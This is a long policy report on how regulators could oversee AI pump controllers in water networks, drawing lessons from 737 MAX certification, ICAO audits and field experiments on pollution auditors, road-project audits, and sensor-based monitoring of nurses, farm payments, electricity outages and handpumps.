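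Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and some of its conclusions are contested. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. Experts told a separate committee, appointed by the US transport secretary, that treating the MAX as a completely new aircraft, rather than a variant of the 737, would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". But the account of how information failed to reach the FAA is well supported, because the numbers of tasks and staff come from government reviews, and the emails and test results come from Boeing's own files.

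Other regulators had good reasons to accept the FAA's decision. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft is designed approves the design, and other countries can accept that approval or repeat some of the work. Repeating it all would have taken specialists that Indonesia and Ethiopia could hardly spare, and even the European Union's regulator had relied largely on the FAA. US airlines' safety record also looked excellent, with only one passenger death on about 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. But that record came mostly from older aircraft, so it could not reveal a problem with a new function on the MAX.

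### How international auditors score a regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for its member countries. Since 1999 it has audited whether national regulators can enforce them. The auditors look at eight "critical elements", each with a rough equivalent for AI in a water network.

| Critical element | What ICAO's auditors look for | Equivalent for an AI pump controller |
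|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A law that gives the regulator its powers | Legal power to inspect the controller |
| Operating regulations | Detailed rules that meet ICAO's standards | Rules on limits, logs and fallbacks |
| State system and functions | An authority with clear duties and a budget | A regulator with money for inspections |
| Qualified technical staff | Trained inspectors, and conditions that keep them | People who can test a controller |
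| Guidance, tools and safety information | Manuals and equipment for inspectors | A test procedure and the vendor's safety notices |
| Licensing and certification | Checks before an airline or pilot starts work | Approval before the AI is switched on |
| Surveillance | Regular inspections of those already licensed | Repeat tests of interlocks and sensors |
| Resolution of safety issues | Proof that faults get fixed | Repairs finished by a deadline |

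Auditors work through several hundred questions and ask for evidence, such as inspection records and staff training files. The country's score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO publishes the scores and can declare a "significant safety concern" when it finds an immediate risk. It cannot fine a country or close an airline.

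A single score can hide a serious weakness. If each of the eight elements had the same number of questions, a country with full marks on six and zero on surveillance and resolution would score 75%. Countries tend to do better on legislation than on qualified staff, as the theory of isomorphic mimicry would predict. A city regulator's scores for surveillance and repairs would therefore be more useful than its average.

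### Shared inspectors and foreign bans

A small country may need an expert in aircraft maintenance for only 40 days a year. Six such countries together need 240 days, which is about one full-time job. Countries in the Eastern Caribbean, the Pacific islands, and parts of East and West Africa share inspectors for this reason. Sharing solves the shortage of staff more easily than the shortage of authority. If a shared inspector can only advise, a national official still has to ground an unsafe aircraft, perhaps against the wishes of a minister whose government owns the airline.

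Aviation also faces pressure from foreign governments that utilities do not. The United States rates foreign regulators, and airlines from a country whose regulator fails cannot add new services to the US. The European Union bans individual airlines, or every airline from a country whose regulator it does not trust. It banned Lion Air from 2007 to 2016. A ban costs airlines money, which gives them a reason to lobby their own government for a stronger regulator.

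These restrictions mainly protect people who fly abroad. Lion Air flight 610 was a domestic flight, and a European ban would not have stopped it. A country whose airlines never fly to the US or Europe also has little to lose from such restrictions.

### Do better scores go with fewer accidents?

Africa has long had both low average audit scores and high accident rates, which fits the idea that oversight saves lives. But poorer countries also tend to have worse runways, less radar and older aircraft, so a simple comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of the regulator from the effects of poverty.

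Accidents are also so rare that most countries' individual records can reveal terrible oversight but not mediocre oversight. Suppose airlines in a small country make 50,000 flights a year, with one fatal accident per million flights. The country has about a 61% chance of no fatal accident in ten years. If its airlines were twice as dangerous, the chance would still be 37%, so ten years without a fatal accident would be weak evidence that they were the safer kind. If they were ten times as dangerous, the chance would fall below 1%.

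Following the same countries over time would give better evidence, but a run of crashes often prompts both reforms and foreign bans. Accidents would probably become less frequent after an unusually bad run even if the reforms had no effect.

A country's ICAO score can be a poor guide to the risks of imported automation, as it was in Indonesia. Indonesia's score rose from about 52% in 2016 to about 80% in 2017, and the EU lifted its ban on the last Indonesian airlines in June 2018. Flight 610 crashed four months later. In statistics that count accidents by the airline's home country, the crash would count against Indonesia, though the most dangerous fault was in a design that the US had approved.

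The evidence is therefore consistent with better scores making flying safer, but it is too weak to show by how much. The scores are more convincing as a way to find specific gaps, such as a regulator with no maintenance inspector, than as a way to predict crashes.

### Applying aviation's checks to a water network

Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS, so one redesign could correct the whole fleet. Because water networks differ from city to city, central approval like aviation's would cover only part of the risk.

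A shared body could still test the standard parts of an AI pump controller, including how it responds when a sensor fails or data stop arriving, while local inspectors check each installation. Both checks matter because the Lion Air crash involved a bad design and a bad sensor. The vendor could do some of the central testing, but the MAX accidents suggest allowing this only if the regulator tests the riskiest functions itself and the vendor's engineers are legally required to report safety concerns directly to the regulator.

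The check that foreign regulators provide in aviation is much harder to copy in other sectors. After the Ethiopian crash, China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. They could do so because the aircraft flew in their airspace. Foreign governments have no such power over a city's water supply. A lender can impose conditions, but it has no equivalent power to ban the system. A neighbouring country that shares a power grid has more comparable leverage, since it can threaten to disconnect.

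Other buyers of the same product could provide some of this pressure. If 20 utilities used one vendor's pump controller, they could agree in advance to all switch to their fallbacks if a dangerous fault occurred in any city, and to stay on them until the vendor explained it. Grounding the MAX left airlines without aircraft they had paid for, but a utility with a working simple controller could keep supplying water and would lose only the savings from the AI.

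## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

Boeing's delegates were employed by the company whose work they checked. A third-party auditor, whose report the regulator relies on, works for a separate private firm, but the conflict of interest can be almost as strong if the audited company chooses and pays that firm. Economists have tested ways to reduce this conflict in randomised experiments, in which randomly chosen sites get a new system of checking. None of these experiments involved AI. They covered factories in India and village roads in Indonesia, where the state had many rules but struggled to enforce them.

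### Ordinary audits in Gujarat

The pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, oversees about 20,000 plants. Its inspections seemed to be failing, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit as well. Each plant hires an audit firm, which is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the board.

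Many auditors in the scheme were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The scheme's seemingly thorough safeguards did not prevent this. Auditors need technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, a team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm can audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board can also strike off auditors who file false reports.

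To check the audit reports, the researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places soon afterwards. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the audit reports gave a reading just below the limit. Auditors reported such readings even for some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring.

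A regulator could look for this kind of bunching with a spreadsheet. If 30 utilities report that their AI pump controllers hand over to the fallback in 55 to 59 seconds, and the limit is 60, an inspector should time a few of the handovers. Engineers may have designed the handover to meet the limit, so bunching alone doesn't prove fraud.

### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a new audit system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

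Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

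| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Audit readings for particulate matter just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for particulate matter just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports by about 80%, although some suspicious bunching remained. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

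Repeating only 20% of the work can be an effective check because an auditor files many reports. If a team invents its results at 15 plants, and each plant has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, there is only a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) that none of the 15 is revisited. A regulator can therefore monitor a busy auditor with far fewer visits than it would need to check every plant itself.

The four changes were tested together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Higher pay without repeat checks would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

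### Pollution fell at the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

That average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. It shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

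The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time. When pollution was just above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Plants with moderate violations therefore had little reason to clean up, even if their pollution was reported honestly.

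The biggest obstacle to copying the scheme elsewhere is probably the need for a regulator that acts on the reports. Gujarat's board already used its powers, and had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Honest reports on AI controllers would achieve much less under a regulator that never acted on them. About 30% of the plants in both groups also filed no report in the first year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. An AI controller should therefore lose its permission to run if its report isn't filed.

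Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300. Those figures depend on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution, and they cover only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges doing the repeat measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

### Gujarat's reform and India's national rules

Gujarat adopted much of the new system. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the researchers' network, describes the reforms as part of what the experiment tested. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, the board's revised scheme of January 2015 includes random assignment, preset fees and repeat checks by academics. 3ie's description includes neither the central pool nor the accuracy bonus. If plants still pay auditors themselves,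 they could delay paying an auditor who gives them a bad report.

3ie thinks the reform succeeded partly because the board had helped run the study, and because industry, auditors and officials already agreed that the old audits didn't work. Reform would be harder in a city where the utility and its AI vendor are happy with a lenient certifier.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental auditors. These also require random assignment and ban auditors from accepting gifts, having a financial interest in the project or auditing their own work. But they leave the amount and payment of fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest created by the way auditors are paid.

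The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project), which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Auditors have an explicit right to enter a site and take samples only when the government assigns them. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

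Even accurate audits need somebody to read them, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that nearly one in five posts at India's central pollution board were vacant in May 2025. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. This protects plants from a corrupt auditor, but it could also let a corrupt official override an honest audit.

### More inspections with little effect

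While testing the new audits, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also found that doubling the rate of government inspections only slightly increased compliance (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, J-PAL's summary of the study, reports that 481 of 960 highly polluting plants received extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three visits a year. The inspectors could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

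The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect and concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while the worst might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from simulations using a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had little effect. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better measurements would make its choices more useful.

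The two experiments' findings on random selection differ because choosing an auditor at random stops a plant from picking a friendly one, while choosing plants at random sends inspectors to many that are already clean. A regulator with few staff could therefore assign AI certifiers at random but send its own inspectors to the riskiest installations, such as those with closed-loop control and overdue interlock tests. It should still make some random visits, because it may misjudge which sites are risky and because inspectors who choose their own sites can avoid inspecting friends.

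Field experiments are useful because audits and inspections can fail even when they seem certain to work. The blogger gulzar05 (2017) questioned what an experiment could add, arguing that third-party audits will obviously reduce pollution. But Gujarat had required such audits since 1996 and many of the reports were false, while doubling inspections barely helped.

### Guaranteed audits of village roads

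Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits reduced theft from road budgets in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road under a national programme that typically granted about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come.

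Olken estimated the theft by comparing what the village claimed to have spent with an estimate of what the road had actually cost. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers what workers had earned. Olken also built test roads to allow for normal losses of material.

Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending from about 28% to 20%, a drop of roughly $700 on a typical grant. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, which could shame officials. Some corruption may have changed form, since officials' relatives got more of the jobs on audited projects.

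A fifth of the money still went missing even though everyone knew the auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as paperwork problems, and seldom had proof of theft. An AI certifier that reads a utility's policies but never tests the controller could similarly miss the most serious faults.

Olken also tried to involve more villagers in monitoring the projects. Project officials had to account for their spending at public meetings, which typically drew 30 to 50 people from a village with about 2,500 adults. Sending hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure clearly reduced missing spending overall.

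The invitations reduced missing wages, perhaps because villagers had a strong reason to check their own pay. The invitations had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the spending. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out without involving the village government, whose leaders could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

City residents have a similar reason to report a dry tap or a broken traffic light. They have much less reason to study a pump controller's logs, and most couldn't interpret them. A complaints line is a good way to learn about the dry tap, provided somebody responds, but an expert still needs to check the controller.

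### How large a fine has to be

An operator that breaks a rule for a year gains *G* but risks a fine of *F*. If the chance of an inspection that year is *p*, and the chance that the inspector notices the violation is *q*, the expected fine is *pqF*. An operator that cares only about money will therefore comply if *F* is greater than *G*/(*pq*).

A regulator with five inspectors, each making 40 visits a year, can make 200 visits. If it has 1,000 sites and spreads the visits evenly, the yearly chance of a visit, *p*, is 0.2. If inspectors spot half of the violations at the sites they visit, the chance of detection, *pq*, is 0.1, and the fine must exceed ten times the gain to deter a violation. For a utility that saves $20,000 a year by skipping interlock tests, the fine would have to be more than $200,000.

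If the law caps fines at $120,000, the regulator could double its staff by hiring five more inspectors, which would lower the necessary fine to $100,000. A better test that let the existing inspectors spot 90% of violations would lower it almost as much, to about $111,000. In Olken's villages *p* was close to 1, and the auditors' weakness was probably a low *q*.

Targeting also helps, but only if the regulator has identified the risky sites correctly. Suppose it makes 160 of its visits to the 200 riskiest sites and 40 to the other 800. The necessary fine drops to 2.5 times the gain at the risky sites but rises to 40 times the gain at the rest.

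A fine's deterrent effect depends on how much the operator expects to pay, which may be far below the legal maximum. Pakistan's power regulator, for example, fined the national grid company far less than it had threatened. If operators expect to pay only half of each fine, fines must be twice as large to have the same effect.

Switching off a public utility's AI is a more practical penalty than closing the utility. If the AI saves $60,000 a year, a one-year suspension costs the utility $60,000 while the fallback keeps the water running. In the example above, that would deter the 200 riskiest utilities from skipping tests, since the penalty needed for them is $50,000, but it would not deter the other 800.

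### Choosing and paying an AI certifier

The Gujarat results suggest that neither the utility nor the AI vendor should choose the certifier or pay it directly, because both usually want the system approved. The regulator could draw a certifier at random from an approved list and pay it from a levy on operators. If a proper test costs $2,500, a levy of $3,000 on each of 40 utilities would pay for 40 tests and eight repeats.

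Where the city is both operator and regulator, a national body should hold the money that pays auditors and assign them by lottery. Mexico City hired DNV to investigate its metro collapse and then fell into a dispute with the firm, which can happen when a government hires its own investigator.

Random assignment needs enough certifiers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but a small country might have only two firms that can test an AI controller. Neighbouring countries could share a list of certifiers. Repeat checks also deter less when each certifier has little work. If the regulator rechecks 20% of jobs, a firm with two jobs a year has a 64% chance of avoiding a recheck, so the regulator may need to recheck every job at first.

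Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business. The certifier of an AI controller probably will, because it has to understand the local network as well as the software. A three-year term with no renewal would let the certifier use that knowledge for longer without giving it a reason to please the utility.

### Repeating tests and planting faults

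For a repeat check, a second team would run some of the same tests without seeing the first team's results. It could feed the controller a stuck pressure reading, cut its data link and send a command beyond its limits, then record whether the interlock worked and how long the fallback took to start. Both teams should note the software version, since an update between visits could change the results even if neither team made a mistake. They could also run the same day's stored data through the model and compare the outputs. For a language-model agent, they would have to repeat this many times and compare failure rates.

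Repeat checks work well for pollution because a factory's chimney emits something measurable whenever the plant runs. A dangerous control failure might happen only once in five years, so a certifier who watched the controller for three days would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing it. A certifier who skipped the visit and reported "no failures" would almost always agree with an honest one, so regulators could not use a repeat visit to tell them apart.

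Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a certifier ran the tests, by planting faults in a test copy of the controller, such as a removed limit, two swapped sensor labels or a disconnected alarm. If a competent certifier finds each fault 80% of the time, the chance of missing all five of five planted faults is only 0.03%. A certifier who never ran the tests would probably miss them all.

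The regulator would have to keep the planted faults secret and vary them, or certifiers would learn to look only for those. It could take new faults, such as the wrong wire labels in Odisha, from accident reports. A certifier who found every planted fault might still miss a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

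## Field trials of sensors and remote monitoring

A certifier might spend three days a year examining an AI controller, whereas a sensor at a customer's tap can measure water pressure every few minutes all year. A city that can't hire enough inspectors might therefore buy sensors. Researchers have tested remote monitoring of nurses, farm payments, electricity supply, handpumps, minibuses and factories. None of these trials involved AI, but they help explain why people respond to some measurements and ignore others.

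### Attendance clocks for nurses in Udaipur

In 2002–03, government health posts in Udaipur district in Rajasthan, India, were closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a test of a remedy, run with Seva Mandir, a local charity, and the district's health administration. Nurses at randomly chosen posts had to stamp a register three times a day with a machine that printed the date and time. A nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. If she did so again, the administration would suspend her.

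The charity monitored nurses on Mondays at 33 posts with a single nurse, and the second nurse three days a week at 16 larger posts. Field officers made unannounced visits to these posts and to 51 others without machines. In the first six months, nurses at the monitored single-nurse posts were present on 59% of Mondays, compared with 30% at the others. Over the next eight months, attendance was 43% in both groups. The exact figures are uncertain because officers made only 71 Monday visits to the comparison posts, but the stamped registers show the same decline.

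Nurses found two ways around the machines. Some broke them, and a few machines looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until she met a monitor at her post, so she could put this off by staying away. Nurses also claimed more and more "exempt days" for work in the villages, and these counted as attendance. A nurse due on 12 days a month could come once, claim five exempt days, miss the other six and lose no pay.

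Seva Mandir collected the readings but could not punish anyone. It sent them to the local health centres, which were supposed to check the exemptions and cut pay. It also sent graphs of the rising exemptions to the district's chief medical officer. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the health administration undermined its own scheme. Nurses were pressing officials to drop it, and accepting excuses was less embarrassing than cancelling a rule that asked nurses to come to work half the time. Patients put little pressure on the officials because most already went to private healers and doctors.

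Actual attendance collapsed but recorded absences did not rise, so an official who read only the absence totals would have thought the scheme was working. A utility could similarly hide an AI pump controller's failures by recording hours of low pressure as planned maintenance.

Officials in another Indian state, Karnataka, started a scheme that produced better attendance data, but they made little use of it because they feared conflict with staff. The monitored health centres also found it harder to hire nurses and technicians. Similar hiring difficulties would be a serious problem for a utility that is already short of engineers.

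### Phone calls to farmers in Telangana

In 2018, the Indian state of Telangana had to hand out cheques to 5.7 million farmers, ideally before the monsoon, so they could buy seed and fertiliser in time. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, tested whether phone calls could improve delivery. The state's agriculture commissioner told 122 randomly chosen local officers that a call centre would ring at least 100 farmers in each officer's area and report the results to the officers and their supervisors. The department did not tell the other 376 officers about the calls.

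The researchers measured the effect with bank records, which covered every farmer. In the monitored areas, 7.8% fewer farmers went unpaid, so about 17,800 more cashed their cheques. The change was small in percentage points, from 83% of farmers paid to a little over 84%. But the calls cost only about $36,000, or $2 per extra farmer paid, and led to the delivery of another $1 million. Farmers without a listed phone number seem to have gained about as much as the rest, although the call centre could not ring them.

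Officers apparently worked harder because they expected their work to be checked, even though the government had attached no reward or penalty to the results. The content of the reports can't have caused the improvement, because the reports came out in July, when farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash.

Telangana's trial looks much more successful than Udaipur's, but it covered only one round of payments, which was mostly over within two months. Udaipur's attendance clocks also worked for the first six months. Officers in Telangana might have relaxed in later rounds if those with poor ratings had faced no consequences. The state government also badly wanted the payments to succeed, with an election coming, whereas Udaipur's health officials had little to gain from strict attendance rules.

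Farmers' answers matched the bank records 89% of the time. But when two officers were compared, the better performer according to the calls was not the better performer according to the bank records in 31% of cases, mostly because each officer's score came from so few calls. Muralidharan and colleagues consider such data good enough for deciding which officers to push harder, but perhaps not for suspending or promoting them.

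A water regulator could use calls in the same way, asking 100 households in each district when they last had water and then sending inspectors to the districts that have gone longest without it. Residents can reliably report a dry tap but not a low chlorine level.

### Outage sensors in Accra

Many electricity regulators depend on outage figures from the utilities they regulate, which *Watching the Grid* (Klugman, Adkins and colleagues, 2021) calls a conflict of interest. The research team built a sensor that plugs into a wall socket, so nobody needs the utility's permission to install it. It measures voltage and frequency every two minutes, reports over the mobile network, and runs on a battery when the power fails. By the end of 2019, the team had enrolled 462 households and businesses at 152 transformers in Accra, Ghana.

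A single sensor may lose power because someone has unplugged it or a prepaid meter has run out of credit. The software therefore counts an outage only if at least two nearby sensors lose power within 100 seconds of each other. If sensors supplied by many different transformers lose power together, the fault is probably higher up the network.

Klugman (2021), in *Speaking Truth to Power*, compared the sensors' readings with figures from the Electricity Company of Ghana. The two sources agreed closely on high- and medium-voltage faults, many of which the company monitored automatically. On the low-voltage lines that reach people's homes, which the company did not monitor automatically, the sensors' figure was 166 times the company's. The company's figure was for September 2018 and the sensors' figure seems to cover a whole quarter, which could explain a factor of three but would still leave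 a gap of about 55 times. The company need not have hidden anything, since it had no instruments on those lines.

Each sensor cost $187, plus about $8 a month for data and computing. Fieldwork, a manager and small payments to the hosts added $100,000 for just over a year. The total for 462 sensors was therefore roughly $230,000 in the first year, or $500 per sensor. Klugman expected newer sensors to cost $30 to $40. At that price, labour would make up most of the total.

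The sensors reported only about 74% of the time, apparently because people unplugged them or switched off the socket. More sensors came back online when staff phoned the hosts. The team put three sensors at most sites to allow for such failures. If each sensor works 74% of the time and they fail independently, at least two of the three will be working 83% of the time. With five sensors, at least two would be working 98% of the time.

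The readings went mainly to researchers and to the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency that was paying for improvements to Ghana's grid. MCC had put $22 million into new transformers that shortened Accra's low-voltage lines. Its evaluation found that voltage improved more in areas that got the transformers than in similar areas, but found no difference in outages. According to MCC (2024), the sensor data also showed that the project had upgraded lines of roughly average quality. Choosing the worst lines could have improved voltage by up to 20% more.

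The agency had planned the work largely from the utility's own data. MCC's *Improving Electricity Quality and Reliability in Ghana* (2025) acknowledges that these data did not capture the true volume of outages. It also reports better results from some of the agency's other investments, including a new substation that cut outages by 44 hours a year.

The sensors in Accra gave a funder good evidence about its spending, but nobody had a duty to respond when a sensor lost power. nLine, the company that grew out of the project, trained utility and regulator staff to use the data. Five years after the first sensors were installed, *Powering Growth and Measuring Impact* (Garnett, 2023) still recommended that MCC explore with its partner countries whether their regulators and utilities could use such technology.

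### Handpumps, minibuses and factory chimneys

*Evaluating Cellular Instrumentation on Rural Handpumps to Improve Service Delivery* (Nagel, Beach and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways of maintaining 181 handpumps in rural Rwanda. Under the usual arrangements, the median repair took about 152 days. More active maintenance cut this to 57 days, and sending mechanics out in response to sensor readings cut it to 21. On average, 68% of pumps were working under the usual arrangements, compared with 91% under the sensor-guided service.

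A similar service in Kyuso, rural Kenya, reduced the average repair time from about 27 days to less than three. In both countries, mechanics were ready to respond when a sensor reported a fault. The same sensors would probably have achieved little in a district with no mechanics or spare parts.

*Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) reports a trial in Nairobi in which the researchers put tracking devices in 255 minibuses and gave randomly chosen owners an app with the data. Drivers pay the owner a daily sum and keep the remaining fares, so they gain from rough driving while the owner pays for repairs. Owners with the app changed the terms they set for drivers, and their costs fell and profits rose. But information about unsafe driving did not make passengers safer, and drivers became more careful only when the researchers paid them to.

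The minibus owners used the data to solve their own problem, damage to their vehicles. Passengers faced much of the danger from speeding but didn't receive the data and couldn't change the drivers' pay. A utility might likewise use sensor data to cut its electricity bill while ignoring low pressure in a poor district that brings in little revenue.

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) studied 317 factories in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat. Monitors in the factories' chimneys continuously sent readings of particulate pollution to the state pollution board, whose private auditors had once filed many false reports. The board put 162 randomly chosen factories into a market in which each had to hold permits for all the particulates it emitted. Factories could buy and sell permits, and any factory that ended up with too few lost money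 from a deposit it had paid in advance.

The factories in the permit market cut their emissions by 20–30% compared with those that stayed under the old rules, and held enough permits 99% of the time. Both groups had the same monitors, so the monitors alone can't explain the difference.

### Who received the readings and who had to act

| Trial | Who received the readings | Who had to act | Result |
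|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses in Udaipur | Local health officials | The same officials, by cutting pay | Attendance rose, then fell back |
| Payments in Telangana | Local officers and their supervisors | Officers, who expected a check | 7.8% fewer farmers unpaid |
| Outages in Accra | Researchers and the funder | Nobody, when an outage occurred | Better evidence about the grid |
| Handpumps in Rwanda | The repair service | Its mechanics | Much faster repairs |
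| Minibuses in Nairobi | Vehicle owners | Owners, if they chose to | Higher profits, no gain in safety |
| Factories in Surat | The pollution board | Factories, which had to hold permits | Emissions 20–30% lower |

Penalties depended more on officials' discretion in Udaipur than in Surat, a difference that is especially useful for designing AI oversight. In Udaipur, a health official had to reject a nurse's excuse and cut her pay each time. In Surat, the board already held the factories' money, and a formula determined how much each would lose. Officials in Surat could still have undermined the market, but only by openly breaking its rules, whereas those in Udaipur only had to accept excuses to avoid imposing penalties.

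Automatic penalties give people a reason to tamper with the monitor, so the rules also have to cover missing readings. The US sulphur dioxide market fills long gaps in a power station's record with high assumed emissions, which makes switching off a monitor expensive. Seva Mandir closed one loophole in its own scheme in September 2007 by requiring nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days, but the scheme had already stopped working by then.

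### After the grant ends

Monitoring equipment needs funding every year, but research grants rarely last long. The Accra sensors depended on mobile data, payments to hosts, and staff who phoned people to have devices plugged back in. Mathematica's *Ghana Power Compact* (2025) describes a network that covered 426 sites in 21 of the electricity company's districts by August 2021. nLine's *GridWatch Public Data* contains measurements from more than 1,300 devices and ends in July 2023.

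Some of the sensors probably ran for longer, because MCC used sensor data in its final evaluation and followed outages until mid-2024. It is unclear whether anyone in Ghana kept them running after that. According to the evaluation, the grid improvements may not last, because the utility is short of money and struggles with maintenance. If the sensors are no longer running, it will be hard to tell whether the power supply is getting worse.

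A later project in Freetown, Sierra Leone, used the same technology for only nine months. The IGC, an economic research centre, reports that sensors in 48 businesses on 12 transformers collected data from November 2024 to July 2025. Nine months is long enough to describe a city's power supply, but too short to detect drift in an AI controller that could start in its second year.

The handpump service in Kyuso has lasted longer because it became part of a business. A local company, FundiFix, now repairs pumps for communities that pay a regular fee, although a trust fund covers some of its costs. Factories in Surat also had a continuing need for the monitors' readings, which they used to trade permits. Gujarat has since opened a second market in Ahmedabad. In both cases, people other than researchers needed the data for their ordinary work.

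A city should budget for the running costs before it buys sensors. In Accra, running each sensor cost about $312 in the first year, on top of the price of the device. At that rate, 50 water-pressure gauges would cost about $15,600 a year to run, or $156,000 over ten years, even if a donor paid for the devices. Cheaper devices would not reduce this cost, because someone would still have to visit the gauges and replace their batteries.

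### Measuring the service an AI controller provides

A regulator can check much of what an AI pump controller does by measuring pressure at customers' taps, without seeing the controller's software. It could similarly measure chlorine in the water, voltage at wall sockets and how long buses take to pass through junctions. These readings stay useful if the utility changes vendor or the vendor changes the model. They also reflect the whole system, including the ordinary forecasts and old valves that a list of AI products would leave out.

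The gauges should have their own sensors, batteries and mobile connections. If the controller's pressure sensor reads too high, the control room's screens will show normal pressure while taps run dry, and a regulator that relies on the same data won't see the problem. The gauges should send their readings to the utility's duty engineer and the regulator at the same time, so that neither can alter them before the other sees them. Neither the vendor nor the utility should choose where the gauges go.

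The regulator also needs to decide in advance what will happen when the readings are bad. In a district with five gauges, for example, a rule could require the duty engineer to switch to the simple controller as soon as three gauges have stayed below the minimum pressure for two hours, and to explain the problem the next day. Missing readings would count as low pressure unless a technician had reported the broken gauge. The utility could claim only two days of planned maintenance a month, because with unlimited exemptions the rule would probably fail as the attendance clocks did.

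Low pressure alone doesn't prove that the AI made a mistake, because a burst main or a power cut can also cause it. The utility could measure the AI's effect by using it in some randomly chosen weeks and the simple controller in others. Whole weeks are better than single days, since a reservoir that one controller leaves nearly empty will cause trouble for the next. Switching would also give staff regular practice with the fallback.

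These readings could help a regulator with few inspectors decide where to send them. Gujarat's pollution board lacked this kind of information when it chose which factories to inspect. With gauges in 40 towns, two water inspectors could start with the five towns that had the worst pressure or the most missing data. They would still need to test interlocks and check the gauges, and they would need the authority to order repairs.

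### Harm that begins before the reading

A pressure gauge at a tap detects a failure only when somebody is already short of water. How much this matters depends on how fast the failure develops. Suppose a reservoir holds enough water for six hours and an AI controller refills it with 20% less than the district uses. The reservoir will take 30 hours to empty, so a gauge that reports its level every hour gives plenty of warning. If the controller stops the pumps completely, the staff have six hours before the reservoir is empty.

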